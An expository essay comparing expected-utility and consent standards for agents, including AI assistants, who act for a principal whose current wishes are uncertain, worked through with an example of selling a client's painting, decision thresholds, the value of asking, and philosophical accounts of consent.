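# Acting for someone whose current wishes are uncertain: expected utility or consent

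## An agent who does not know what the principal wants now

An agent is a person or AI system that acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. For example, a lawyer settles a claim for a client, a niece pays the bills of an uncle in hospital, or an AI assistant books its user's flight. Usually the principal has said what to do and the agent does it. Acting for the principal becomes difficult when the agent has to decide something without knowing what the principal wants at that moment.

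There are two main views of how a loyal agent should act without knowing what the principal wants now. Under the expected-utility standard, the agent chooses the act with the highest probability-weighted value according to the principal's preferences, so a good enough prediction of the principal's wishes can justify acting. Under the consent standard, the agent may do only what the principal has permitted and not withdrawn, however good the prediction. Two other positions fall between these. Under the law of agency, the agent's power depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal now wishes, based on the principal's words and conduct. Defenders of hypothetical consent rely on what the principal would agree to if asked.

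### A loyal agent with nothing at stake

Economists use the words "principal" and "agent" for a different problem, in which the agent has interests of its own. Sitkoff (2013) describes the worry as one of divergence, since the agent has discretion that the principal cannot fully observe and may use it for private benefit. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, set out the standard model. A principal pays a wage w to an agent, whose effort e affects the chances of each possible outcome x. The principal's utility is x − w, and the agent's is u(w) − v(e), the value of the wage less the cost of the effort. Everyone knows what the principal wants, but no court can verify the agent's effort, so under a fixed wage the agent picks the lowest level. The principal therefore makes pay depend on the outcome, while keeping the contract attractive enough for the agent to sign. If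 the agent is loyal and bears no private cost, this incentive problem disappears, but the agent may still not know what the principal wants, and a bonus would not help it find out.

The legal meaning of agency is closer to this second situation. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, agency arises when one person, the principal, "manifests assent" to having someone else act for them and under their control, and the other person agrees. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, describes such an agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality in dealings with others, rather than a substitute for the principal. The principal can issue new instructions midway or end the agent's authority. An agent who has lost touch with the principal is therefore in an awkward position, because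 the person entitled to direct the work is temporarily not doing so.

### Four sources of uncertainty

The principal may never have stated a wish, either because they kept it private or because they had none. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, think it unlikely that anyone has a settled preference between every pair of options, and give the example of a viewer choosing from a film-streaming service. If the viewer has not yet formed a preference, someone picking a film for them can at best predict what preference they would form. Strohmaier and Messerli also treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, whereas many economists have treated talk of preference as shorthand for behaviour. The agent's question makes better sense on the mental-state view, because a principal may want something without ever having had the chance to choose it.

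An instruction may also be incomplete. Principals can rarely specify what the agent should do in every future circumstance, as Sitkoff notes, and writing instructions even for the circumstances they do foresee is almost always impractical. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, gives the example of a customer who asks a mechanic to repair a car's brakes. The customer doesn't specify the size of the socket or which way to turn it, and the mechanic wouldn't take the request as permission to open a laboratory for new braking technology. The request is harder to interpret if the mechanic finds that the discs need replacing, at twice the expected price. An agent with an incomplete instruction still has some words to interpret, unlike an agent whose principal never stated a wish.

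An agent can also be uncertain because the facts behind a clear and complete instruction have changed. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the effect of new information with an example in which you hold a lottery ticket in each hand. You are indifferent between them until you learn that the left-hand ticket is the winner, and then you want that one. You wanted a winning ticket all along, and only your information changed. An agent often gets such news before the principal does. If you had sent someone to fetch the right-hand ticket and they then learned that the left-hand one had won, in one sense you would still want the right-hand ticket, because you hadn't heard the news, but in another you plainly would not.

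Finally, the principal's preferences may have changed. A child who wanted to be a firefighter grows up to prefer tax accountancy, and new facts about the two jobs may not fully explain the change. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if it does not rest on the person's other preferences together with their beliefs. They argue that fundamental preferences sometimes change, though they acknowledge a traditional view that only our information does. Below, "preference change" means a change in what the principal wants that is not merely a change in their information.

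If only the principal's circumstances have changed, the agent can work out what the principal's old preferences imply now. If the preferences themselves have changed, the same reasoning can leave the agent confident in a conclusion based on what the principal used to want. The two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart from outside. For example, a client who stops ordering wine may be following a doctor's advice or may no longer like it.

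### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number for how much a person prefers an outcome: a walker who would most like to be dry with free hands, would next choose to be dry and carrying an umbrella, and would least like to be wet might assign these outcomes 10, 5 and 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the formula

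EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the person does A, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. If the walker thinks rain 60 per cent likely, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should take it.

If the walker's ranking stays the same but dry with free hands is worth 8, dry with the umbrella 4 and wet 2, the advice reverses. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. To maximise a principal's expected utility, an agent therefore needs some idea of how much the principal cares about each difference between outcomes, as well as the order of their preferences.

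Bentham and Mill understood utility as pleasure or happiness, and John Broome takes it to measure what is objectively better. Most contemporary decision theorists take it to measure preference, and the expected-utility standard for agents uses the same definition. The preferences need not be selfish. If the principal would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners, the agent counts the gift as the better outcome. The utilities therefore come from the principal, but the probabilities have to come from the agent, who makes the decision. They express how confident the agent is about the world and about the principal.

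*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rivals to expected utility theory, calls expected utility "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality" but also lists challenges to it, including imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Both easily arise when an agent acts for someone else. Few agents could honestly put a single figure on the chance that a client has changed her mind, and the client may be more or less cautious than the agent.

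### Consent, and what can stand in for it

Consent is express when a person gives it in words, in writing or by some other direct sign, such as raising a hand in a vote. It is implied when a person's conduct, or even silence, conveys it. For example, if a chairman proposes moving the meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections, members who stay silent have consented to Tuesday. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998) calls this "tacit" consent and requires a clear choice, free of coercion. An old legal definition by Bouvier, which Imbrisevic still finds useful in *Carlos Nino's Conception of Consent in Crime*, also covers signs, actions, facts, inaction and silence, so long as they "raise a presumption that the consent has been given".

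Express and implied consent are both actual consent, because in each case the person did something, or refrained from doing something, that others could observe. Philosophers dispute whether consent must be observable, and *Consent* (Dougherty 2021) lists as an open question whether a mental attitude could be enough by itself. An agent cannot inspect the principal's attitudes and in practice has to rely on words and conduct. Lawyers call words and conduct that express a wish or a permission "manifestations".

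Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would give if asked. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim relies on it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three meanings of the phrase: what fully rational people would agree to, what real people could or would have agreed to if someone had pressed them, and what real people would have agreed to had they been able. According to the encyclopedia, only the last seems to be a genuine justification by consent, and this meaning covers the surgeon's case. Appeals to the other two are really arguments that an arrangement is good or acceptable, whether or not anyone consents to it.

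Two more terms, substituted judgement and best interests, come from medicine, where someone must often decide for a patient who lacks the capacity to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* presents them as the law's two general standards. Under substituted judgement, the person deciding tries to make the decision the patient would have made. For example, a daughter continues her father's treatment because he always said he was a fighter and would want it continued. Under best interests, the person deciding asks what would be good for the patient. Doctors use this standard when they relieve the pain of an infant, who has never had a view on treatment. A patient's wishes still matter under best interests, because getting what one values is a large part of faring well on any reasonable theory, but other parts of the patient's welfare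 count too.

Several of these ideas are easy to confuse. Hypothetical consent and substituted judgement both depend on what the person would have said, but people invoke hypothetical consent as a kind of permission, whereas substituted judgement is a method for reaching a decision. Substituted judgement can also lead to a different choice than expected utility, because a surrogate who follows the patient's most likely decision has not considered how bad it would be if that guess were wrong, which expected utility takes into account. Doctors defer to patients who have the capacity to decide, and turn to a surrogate only when that capacity is missing. Most principals still have it and are only out of reach, for example because they are on a plane or asleep.

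### Mara's painting

Mara owns a painting. Her agent, who arranges the storage and insurance of her pictures, has received an offer for it that expires tonight, and nobody can reach her before then. The agent earns nothing from a sale and wants only to do right by her. Selling is worth +10 to Mara if she wants to sell and −15 if she does not. Keeping the painting is worth 0 either way. The loss might be larger than the gain because another buyer may come along, while a painting sold by mistake is hard to get back.

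In case A, Mara has never mentioned selling, but the agent knows her well and puts the chance that she would want to sell at 0.8. In case B, she told the agent three years ago to accept an offer of this kind if one came, and she has never withdrawn the instruction. The agent now puts the chance that she still wants to sell at 0.4.

In Case A the principal never stated a wish, while in Case B Mara gave an instruction that may now be out of date. We don't know whether her circumstances or her preferences have changed. The painter's reputation may have risen since she spoke, or she may have grown fond of the picture. Anyone who thinks an agent should treat those two possibilities differently will want to know which it is.

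Unlike the walker with the umbrella, who was unsure about the weather, Mara's agent is unsure what Mara wants, and this affects how the outcomes must be described. Strohmaier and Messerli explain that in Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, the utility of an outcome must not depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. "The painting is sold" therefore cannot be an outcome, because its value depends on what Mara wants. The outcomes have to be "sold, as she wished" and "sold, against her wish". The figures +10 and −15 also place a Mara who wants to sell and a Mara who does not on a single scale, which the example assumes is possible.

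| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| What Mara has said | Nothing about selling | "Accept such an offer", three years ago, never withdrawn |
| Agent's probability that she wants to sell | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Expected-utility standard | Sell | Keep |
| Consent standard | The agent may not sell | The agent may sell |
| Agency law, on its usual reading | No authority to sell | No authority to sell |

Under the expected-utility standard, the agent sells the painting in case A and keeps it in case B, because selling has an expected utility of +5 in A and −5 in B. Under the consent standard, the agent has no permission to sell in A but may sell in B, where an earlier permission still stands. That permission does not by itself oblige the agent to sell, and whether Mara's old instruction also creates a duty to accept the offer is a separate question.

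Agency law, on its usual reading, does not authorise either sale. An agent has actual authority, the legal power to act for the principal, only when the principal's words or conduct give the agent reason to believe that the principal wants the act done, and the agent does believe it. In case A the agent believes that Mara wants the sale, but nothing she said or did about selling supports that belief. In case B Mara did say something about selling, but the agent no longer believes that she wants the sale.

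## The case for maximising the principal's expected utility

Defenders of the expected-utility standard base their case on an agent's purpose. Mara employs an agent because she cannot attend to all her affairs herself and wants them handled as she would choose. If she were present tonight and knew everything her agent knows, she would do what she most wanted. The agent stands in for her, so it should come as close to that choice as its evidence allows. When the evidence leaves her wishes in doubt, the agent should weigh each possibility by its probability and by how much depends on it, as the walker with the umbrella does with the weather.

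On this view, an instruction is evidence of what the principal wants. Mara usually knows her own wishes better than anyone else does, so a clear instruction from this morning will settle nearly every question. An instruction from three years ago is weaker evidence, and the agent should weigh it together with whatever she has since bought, refused or complained about. An instruction can also affect which choice is best for Mara, because she may rely on it. If she has promised the proceeds of the painting to her brother because she expects her agent to sell it, keeping the painting would be worse for her, and the agent should take that into account. But the instruction has no authority beyond what it reveals about her wishes and what she has come to rely on. Defenders of the consent standard reject this claim.

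### The rule and its roots

An agent who follows the standard takes two averages, one over what an act may lead to and one over what the principal may want. Boutilier (2003) calls the result "expected expected utility". For an act a, it is

EEU(a) = Σ_u P(u | E) × [ Σ_o P(o | a) × u(o) ]

where E is the agent's evidence, u runs over the utility functions the principal might have, and P(u | E) is the probability that u is really hers. The inner sum is ordinary expected utility, worked out as if u were certainly correct. Mara has two candidate utility functions, one on which the sale is worth +10 and one on which it is worth −15. Boutilier warns that the result depends on how one writes the functions down. Doubling every number in one of them describes the same preferences but gives them twice the influence, so the rule depends on the common scale that Mara's example assumes.

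The rule comes from Bayesian decision theory, in which a person expresses uncertainty as probabilities, revises them as evidence arrives and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The economist John Harsanyi (1979) argued in *Bayesian Decision Theory, Rule Utilitarianism, And Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* that no other criterion was consistent with rationality. The usual support for expected utility is a set of axioms about consistent choice, and *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* gives four. In the standard list, a person can compare any two options, and the comparisons never run in a circle. If they prefer one option to another, they still prefer it when both come with the same chance of some third option. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if maximising expected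 utility.

Harsanyi's utilitarianism extends this to many people. He assumed that everyone in a society satisfies the axioms, as does someone judging policies on their behalf, and that the judge favours a policy whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. He concluded that the judge must rank policies by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

The same mathematics applies to one principal with uncertain wishes, if we replace the members of society with the different things Mara might want. A loyal agent should surely prefer an act that is better for her whichever of these she wants. An agent who accepts this, and whose own choices satisfy the axioms, must rank acts by a weighted sum of her possible utility functions. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, but the probability that each function is hers is the natural choice for an agent trying to serve Mara as she actually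 is. The common complaint that utilitarianism may impose a loss on one person for another's benefit doesn't apply here, because Mara would receive both the gains and the losses from her agent's gambles.

Harsanyi takes utility to measure preference, but he does not count every preference a person might express. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he distinguishes actual preferences, which people show in their choices and statements, from informed preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. For example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A, so Harsanyi counts him as preferring A. Harsanyi also excludes compulsions, such as constant hand-washing, and tastes adopted because they are fashionable.

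Informed preferences still belong to the person who has them. Harsanyi defers to patients' considered judgement about whether to take painkillers, and he mentions that Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly. But an agent who follows Harsanyi may depart from what the principal would say if asked. If Mara wants to keep the painting only because she mistakenly expects a museum to exhibit it, an agent who knows the truth could count her as wanting to sell. Harsanyi accepts that nobody can observe informed preferences directly. The agent has to estimate them and may be wrong about which of Mara's reasons matter to her.

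Computer scientists study a version of the same problem in assistance games, where a person knows what they want, a machine doesn't, and both receive the same reward. In a customer-service example in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the assistant doesn't know the user's utility function and picks the action with the highest expected payoff to the user. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that the person's behaviour becomes evidence of what they value. The machine's uncertainty about those values can also give it a reason to leave its off-switch working.

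Maximising may be difficult even for a perfectly loyal assistant. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated rounds in which the person acts on a private preference and the assistant responds after seeing only the act. Over many rounds, their method guarantees about 63 per cent of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. This is a worst-case result, and a defender can reply that an agent should aim to maximise expected utility even if it may not succeed.

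### When the agent should sell

If p is the probability that Mara wants to sell, selling has an expected utility of

10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15

which comes to 8 − 3 = +5 in case A and 4 − 9 = −5 in case B, as before. Selling is better than keeping only if p is above 0.6.

More generally, let G be what the principal gains if the agent acts and she wanted it to, and L what she loses if the agent acts and she didn't, both compared with doing nothing. The agent should act if the probability that she wants the act is above

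p* = L / (L + G)

which for Mara is 15/25 = 0.6. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used a threshold of this kind in LookOut, a Microsoft research program from the 1990s. LookOut examined each email its user opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz's team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

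The threshold depends on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut should need a higher probability before acting. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold should be lower. Users could also set LookOut's thresholds directly, which Horvitz regards as implicitly relying on utilities. For example, if Mara told her agent to sell only when 90 per cent sure, she would be implying that an unwanted sale was nine times as bad as a wanted sale was good.

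### Why the likeliest wish is not enough

A simpler rule would be to work out what the principal most probably wants and do that. If the probability that Mara wants to sell is 0.55, an agent following this rule would accept the offer. But selling has an expected utility of 5.5 − 6.75 = −1.25, so the agent should keep the painting. For any probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the two rules lead to opposite choices. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that a decision rule should weigh every possible outcome of an act by its probability, rather than consider only the most likely one.

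Maximising expected utility can also mean choosing an option that would not be the principal's first choice, whatever she turns out to want. Suppose an assistant has to book a restaurant for a dinner next month, and there is a 0.55 chance that its user will want steak and a 0.45 chance that she will want fish. A steakhouse is worth 10 to her if she wants steak and 0 if she wants fish, and a fish restaurant is worth the reverse. An Italian restaurant is worth 7 either way. The steakhouse has an expected utility of 5.5, the fish restaurant 4.5 and the Italian restaurant 7. The assistant should book the Italian restaurant, even though she is certain to prefer one of the other two.

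### The value of asking

In the original example, the agent can't reach Mara. If it could, it would sell the painting if she said yes and keep it if she said no. In case A, asking her would give an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 5 for selling without asking, so asking is worth 3. In case B, asking would give 4, compared with 0 for keeping the painting, so asking is worth 4. The agent should spend no more than these amounts, on Mara's behalf, to get a message to her.

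Asking is worth 4 in case B, where the agent would otherwise leave things as they are, because there is a 0.4 chance that the answer will secure a gain of 10. It is worth only 3 in case A, where there is a 0.2 chance that the answer will prevent a loss of 15. Asking is worth most when p is 0.6, where it is worth 6, and it is worth nothing when no answer could change what the agent does. Leaving aside the time and trouble it takes, asking never has a negative value for an agent who acts well on the answer, because the agent could always ignore the answer.

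If asking lowers Mara's utility by 1, perhaps because she dislikes being interrupted, the agent should keep the painting without asking when p is below 0.1, sell without asking when p is above 14/15 (about 0.93), and ask in between. Horvitz built two such thresholds into LookOut, which did nothing at low probabilities, asked the user at intermediate ones and went ahead at high ones. Mara's agent should ask over a wide range because the sale matters much more than the interruption. With less at stake the range would shrink, and an assistant that asked about every trivial choice would serve its user badly.

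The agent may also learn about the principal's wishes without asking the principal. Horvitz (2007) lists both further observation and conversation as reasons for an assistant to pause before acting. Suppose that Mara's sister can be reached tonight and is right about Mara's wishes nine times out of ten, whatever they are. In case A, an agent who follows the sister's opinion has an expected utility of 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 15 = 6.9. Consulting her is therefore worth 1.9, nearly two-thirds of the value of asking Mara herself. In case B it is worth 2.7. An expected-utility maximiser treats the sister's opinion as a less reliable version of Mara's own answer.

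### How an instruction ages

Because an old instruction is evidence about the present, its strength depends on how often people change their minds. A simple model has two states, in which Mara either wants to accept an offer of this kind or does not. Suppose she switches from either state to the other at an average rate of 0.1 a year. If p(t) is the chance that she wants to sell t years after telling her agent to, then p falls as she changes her mind and rises as she changes it back:

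dp/dt = −0.1p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 − 0.2p

Since she certainly wanted to sell when she gave the instruction, p(0) = 1, and the solution is

p(t) = ½ + ½e^(−0.2t)

The chance that she still wants what she asked for falls towards a half over time, because after long enough she may have changed her mind any number of times, and her instruction is no longer evidence of what she wants now.

| Time since the instruction | Chance she wants to sell | Expected utility of selling | Value of asking |
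|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 months | 0.93 | +8.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 years | 0.77 | +4.4 | 3.4 |
| 8 years | 0.60 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 20 years | 0.51 | −2.3 | 5.1 |

If the agent cannot ask Mara, it should act on the instruction for about eight years and then stop. If it can ask at a cost of 1, it should rely on the instruction for only about 8.6 months, and after that check with her before accepting an offer.

In case B the agent puts the chance at 0.4 after three years. The passage of time alone cannot explain this, since the model's probability is 0.77 at that point and never falls below a half, so the agent must have learned something else. For example, Mara may have taken the painting out of storage and hung it above her desk. Suppose she is five times as likely to do this if she has changed her mind as if she has not. By Bayes's rule, the odds that she still wants to sell are then divided by five, falling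 from about 3.4 to 1 (0.77 to 0.23) to about 0.69 to 1, a probability of about 0.41. The agent should therefore keep the painting, although it should have sold without this evidence.

The figure of 0.1 a year is invented, and an agent would rarely know the true rate. If Mara changed her mind twice as often, both times would halve, from eight years to four and from 8.6 months to 4.3. She might also be slower to return to wanting to sell than to turn against it. If she turned against selling at a rate of 0.1 a year but came back to it at only 0.05, the chance that she wants to sell would fall to 0.6 after about six years and eventually settle at a third.

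The model also assumes that Mara's chance of dropping a wish doesn't depend on how long she has held it. Economists call such a process Markovian, and Krishna and Sadowski model choice over time by people with Markovian beliefs about their future tastes. But someone who has wanted the same thing for 20 years may well be less likely to change her mind than someone who began wanting it last week.

The model also does not allow the agent to influence Mara's wishes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change from round to round but fix the sequence before the game begins. They prove that if preferences can respond to earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well. An agent that regularly sends Mara flattering valuations of the picture is in this second situation, because it may be helping to create the wish it is trying to predict.

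### Keeping options open

If the agent cannot find out what Mara wants before the offer expires, it may be able to let her decide later. Suppose the buyer will accept a contract that Mara can cancel within a week, and that she will be back in time to do so. The contract carries a fee that lowers her utility by 1 whether or not she cancels. The contract is worth 9 if she wants to sell, and −1 if she doesn't, because she then cancels and loses only the fee. Its expected utility is 7.2 − 0.2 = 7 in case A, which is higher than for an outright sale, and 3.6 − 0.6 = 3 in case B, which is higher than for keeping the painting. Asking her before the offer expires would have the same expected utility if asking lowered her utility by 1, since Mara makes the choice herself either way.

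Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied the connection between uncertain tastes and open options. Someone who knows what she will want should be willing to commit herself to it now. If she strictly prefers the menu {a, b} to both {a} and {b}, in Kraus and Sagi's statement of the result, she behaves as if she is unsure of her future tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of choosing a menu now for a dinner several months away. In Kreps's formula, the value of a menu x is

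V(x) = Σ_s max_{b in x} U(b, s)

where s runs over the tastes she might have and b over the dishes on the menu. She takes the best dish for each possible taste and then adds up the results. Someone who has to commit in advance can only add up the results for each dish and take the best total, which is never larger.

In the earlier dinner example, suppose a hotel restaurant serves both steak and fish, cooked slightly less well, so that each is worth 9 to someone who wants it. The user will order at the table, when she knows what she wants, so the hotel is worth 0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 9 = 9, compared with 7 for the Italian restaurant. Similarly, when LookOut could not tell which day an email referred to, it displayed the whole week and let the user pick.

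An agent can also infer from Kreps's result that a principal who pays extra for refundable tickets is probably unsure of her plans, and should hesitate before treating her first choice as final. But her taste for flexibility does not show how unsure she is. Kreps's formula contains no separate probabilities, and a small chance of caring a great deal can produce the same choice of menu as a large chance of caring a little. Ahn and Sarver show how to separate the chance of caring from how much she would care by also looking at what people later choose from the menu. The agent would therefore keep track of how often she returns a ticket.

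Kreps assumed that extra options never make anyone worse off. Dekel and colleagues drop this assumption because people sometimes want to commit themselves, to strengthen their position with others, avoid temptation or keep a decision simple. Mara might want the sale to be final because she knows she would regret it for a week and then be glad. If so, an agent who paid for the right to cancel would be spending her money to make her worse off.

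## The case for requiring the principal's consent

Suppose Mara's agent in case A could predict her wishes perfectly. Under the consent standard, it still could not sell her painting tonight, because the painting is hers and she has never said that anyone may sell it. Even an accurate belief about what she wants does not authorize the agent to act without her consent.

By consenting, a person can change other people's duties. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives the example of a mug that others may not take, but that they can borrow without wronging you if you give permission. Philosophers call this ability a normative power. Promising is another, since it creates a new duty for the person who promises. According to *Consent and Normativity*, nearly all philosophers and non-philosophers believe that consent can change duties in this way.

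Consent alone does not determine whether an act is right. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines borrowing a friend's car to reach the airport. The friend's consent removes the wrong of taking the car without permission, but taking it may still be wrong if the trip is trivial and the friend's family needs the car. An act can also be right without consent. Bolinger would allow someone to take the mug if that were the only way to save a life and would barely inconvenience its owner.

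Without an emergency of that kind, even a welcome act can wrong someone who has not permitted it. In *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case*, Lillehammer imagines students raiding his bookshelf while he is away at a conference. He thinks the raid is not legitimate even though he might have lent them the books if they had asked. The students made a decision that was his to make, even if he would have agreed.

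Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, traces the importance of consent to the value of autonomy, which he divides into nonalienation and sovereignty. A person has nonalienation when their own deep commitments determine how a matter turns out, and sovereignty when they have the last word. If the agent sells in case A, the result will probably fit Mara's commitments, but the agent will have had the last word. Enoch admits that this explanation is not very deep, since being sovereign over something is almost the same as having the power to consent to it. It will do little to persuade someone who values having the last word only as a way of getting what they want. Renzo offers such a person a little more reason to value consent. You might want to give a friend permission to use your car as a sign of friendship, without caring whether they ever drive it. A friend who correctly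 predicted your permission and took the car would deprive you of the chance to give it.

### Whose decision it is

An agent who maximises expected utility could reply that it respects Mara's will by giving it so much weight. Groll argues in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) that this may not be enough. He compares two patients, Bob and Carl, who both need surgery to fit a feeding tube and both refuse it. Bob is competent and thinks the operation is not worth the risk. Carl is confused, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and has never been competent to make such decisions. Suppose the person deciding for Carl calls off the surgery because Carl does not want it, having concluded that operating against such strong opposition would do him more harm than good.

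Both men get what they want because they want it, but their refusals play different parts in the decision. Groll calls Carl's refusal substantially decisive because it is one consideration about what is good for him that happens to outweigh the rest. Bob's refusal should be structurally decisive, meaning that it settles the matter by making the doctor's other thoughts about his good irrelevant. If the doctor weighs Bob's refusal against the benefits of surgery and tells him she has decided not to operate, Bob can object that it was not her decision to make. She has done what he wanted because he wanted it, but she has still failed to respect his will.

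Groll explains the difference by comparing demands with testimony. Someone's assurance that a claim is true gives you little reason to believe it if you already have strong evidence that it is false. But you can have reason to comply with a demand from someone entitled to make it even if you know that no good will come of it. An expected-utility maximiser treats all of Mara's instructions as testimony about her wishes. On Groll's view, a competent person's decisions about her own good also have the force of demands. Van Oosterum calls this an "exclusionary strategy" and finds it in Enoch's work as well. The name comes from Joseph Raz, who held that some reasons exclude others from consideration.

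In case A, Mara has made no demand. Groll considers a similar example in which Sabina secretly pays off the debts of her friend Ernest, who has never imagined that anyone might do so. Sabina does not act against Ernest's will, because he has none about this. Groll still counts her as acting paternalistically, since she acts for Ernest's good without letting his will settle what she does. An agent that sells Mara's painting acts similarly, because it treats her probable wish as a strong reason, multiplies that reason's weight by 0.8 and decides for itself whether the result is high enough.

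Groll thinks some such acts are permissible. He imagines two employers who ban trans fats from the company cafeteria for their employees' good. Eleanor's employees unanimously oppose the ban, while Zella's have asked for one. Neither employer treats the employees' will as settling the matter, but Groll thinks only Eleanor acts wrongly, because she is correcting what she regards as their poor judgement. Mara's agent has no low opinion of her judgement and would obey her at once if she answered the telephone, so by this test it resembles Zella. But Groll concedes that the test is less intuitive where a person clearly has a right to make the choice. Mara clearly has that right over the sale of her own painting, so the objection to selling in case A depends more on her ownership than on any disrespect by the agent.

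### Scope, conditions and withdrawal

Someone who consents to one thing has not consented to everything that resembles it. If Lillehammer lets a student take "some" of his books, the student may not take them all, although in formal logic "some" is compatible with "all". People interpret permissions using shared expectations, including those about deadlines and unforeseen events. Israel (2024) argues in *Caring for Valid Sexual Consent* that consent is valid only if the person giving it can justifiably trust the recipient to stay within its scope. If so, an agent that goes beyond one permission makes it harder for the principal to give valid consent again.

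In case B, Mara's old permission means the agent would not wrong her by selling the painting. But as Enoch notes, consent can make an act permissible without settling whether anyone ought to do it, so an agent who doubts that Mara still wants to sell may keep the painting for her sake. However, "accept such an offer" sounds like an order as well as a permission. If the order still stands, Groll's view seems to require the agent to obey it, however doubtful the benefit. A consent theorist who thinks the agent may keep the painting has to explain why Mara's words were only a permission, or why the order has lapsed.

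One explanation is that her words carried an unspoken condition. *Elusive Consent*, a paper on consent to sex, uses the philosopher Tom Dougherty's idea of a dealbreaker, a feature that would make someone unwilling to go ahead if they knew about it. The paper argues that consent given in ignorance of a dealbreaker is invalid, even if nobody lied. If Mara agreed to sell the picture because she thought the painter was a minor figure, and he has since become famous, she may never have consented to selling a famous painter's work.

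Consent theorists have to use this idea sparingly. If anything that might now make Mara reluctant counted as an unspoken condition, her permission would last only as long as the agent predicted that she still wanted to sell, and the consent standard would then depend on prediction. *Elusive Consent* suggests that the recipient of consent may ignore unusual dealbreakers that people conventionally ignore, such as a partner's star sign, but not a possibility that the circumstances have made likely or brought to the recipient's attention. Mara's agent therefore need not ask whether she would object to the buyer's star sign, but it should not overlook a tenfold rise in the painter's prices.

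Mara can also withdraw her permission at any time before the sale, for any reason or none, by sending a message. The agent would then wrong her by selling the painting. But suppose she decided last month that she no longer wanted it sold, and told nobody. Whether the agent still has her permission depends on what consent is.

### A state of mind or an act

On what Renzo calls the mental-state view, people consent by forming an attitude, such as mentally giving up their claim that someone not do something. On the behavioural view, they must also communicate it, or at least try to. If consent is only a state of mind, Mara's private decision seems to have ended her permission, so the agent would wrong her by selling, though nobody could blame it. Defenders of the mental-state view rely on this distinction between wrongdoing and blame, including in the opposite case. If you have silently agreed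 to lend your mug, someone who takes it does nothing impermissible, but deserves blame if they had no good reason to think you agreed.

Even on this view, wanting something is different from consenting to it. You might consent to a tiresome acquaintance coming to your party while hoping he stays at home. The 0.8 probability in case A is the chance that Mara would want to sell, and she can hardly have given up any claim about an offer she hasn't heard of.

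One argument for the mental-state view is that it gives people more control over what others may do to them. Renzo points out that if consent had no effect until the recipient understood it, a spam filter could prevent you from lending your bicycle by blocking your email. He also imagines a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from the father's car. The father does not want his son to become a thief, so he silently decides to let him have the money. Renzo thinks that the father has consented and that the son has not stolen, though he acknowledges that some people would call this forgiveness instead.

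Bolinger argues that communication must ordinarily be enough for consent, whatever the person privately thinks. Her five-step argument begins with an imaginary world without consent.

1. Arnold wants Beth to perform an operation that is not strictly necessary but would probably improve his life. In this world, operating on him is permissible only if he really does want it, in a stable and autonomous way.
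2. Arnold may be insincere or mistaken about what he wants. However firmly he assures her, Beth risks doing him a serious wrong and owing him compensation, whereas she wrongs nobody by refusing.
3. A conscientious surgeon might reasonably refuse, which would leave Arnold without an operation he wants. Part of the purpose of consent is to solve this problem, by letting Arnold take responsibility for the risk that he is wrong about his own wishes.
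4. If consent required a particular state of mind, Arnold's signature would only be evidence of it. Beth would face the same gamble as before, and consent would have failed in its purpose.
5. The state of mind therefore cannot be necessary, and an observable act of communicating consent must ordinarily be sufficient.

Someone who says "I promise" has a duty to keep their word even if they did not mean it. Similarly, if you tell your flatmate to feel free to borrow your car for the weekend, you cannot complain that they took it without consent, even if you were not thinking about what you said.

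Bolinger adds two conditions to prevent people from consenting by accident. It must be public knowledge in the community that the behaviour communicates consent, and people must be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden. A newcomer who raises her hand at an auction has made a bid, unless the auctioneer can tell that she does not know the custom. But failing to resist cannot count as consent to sex, because resisting may be dangerous.

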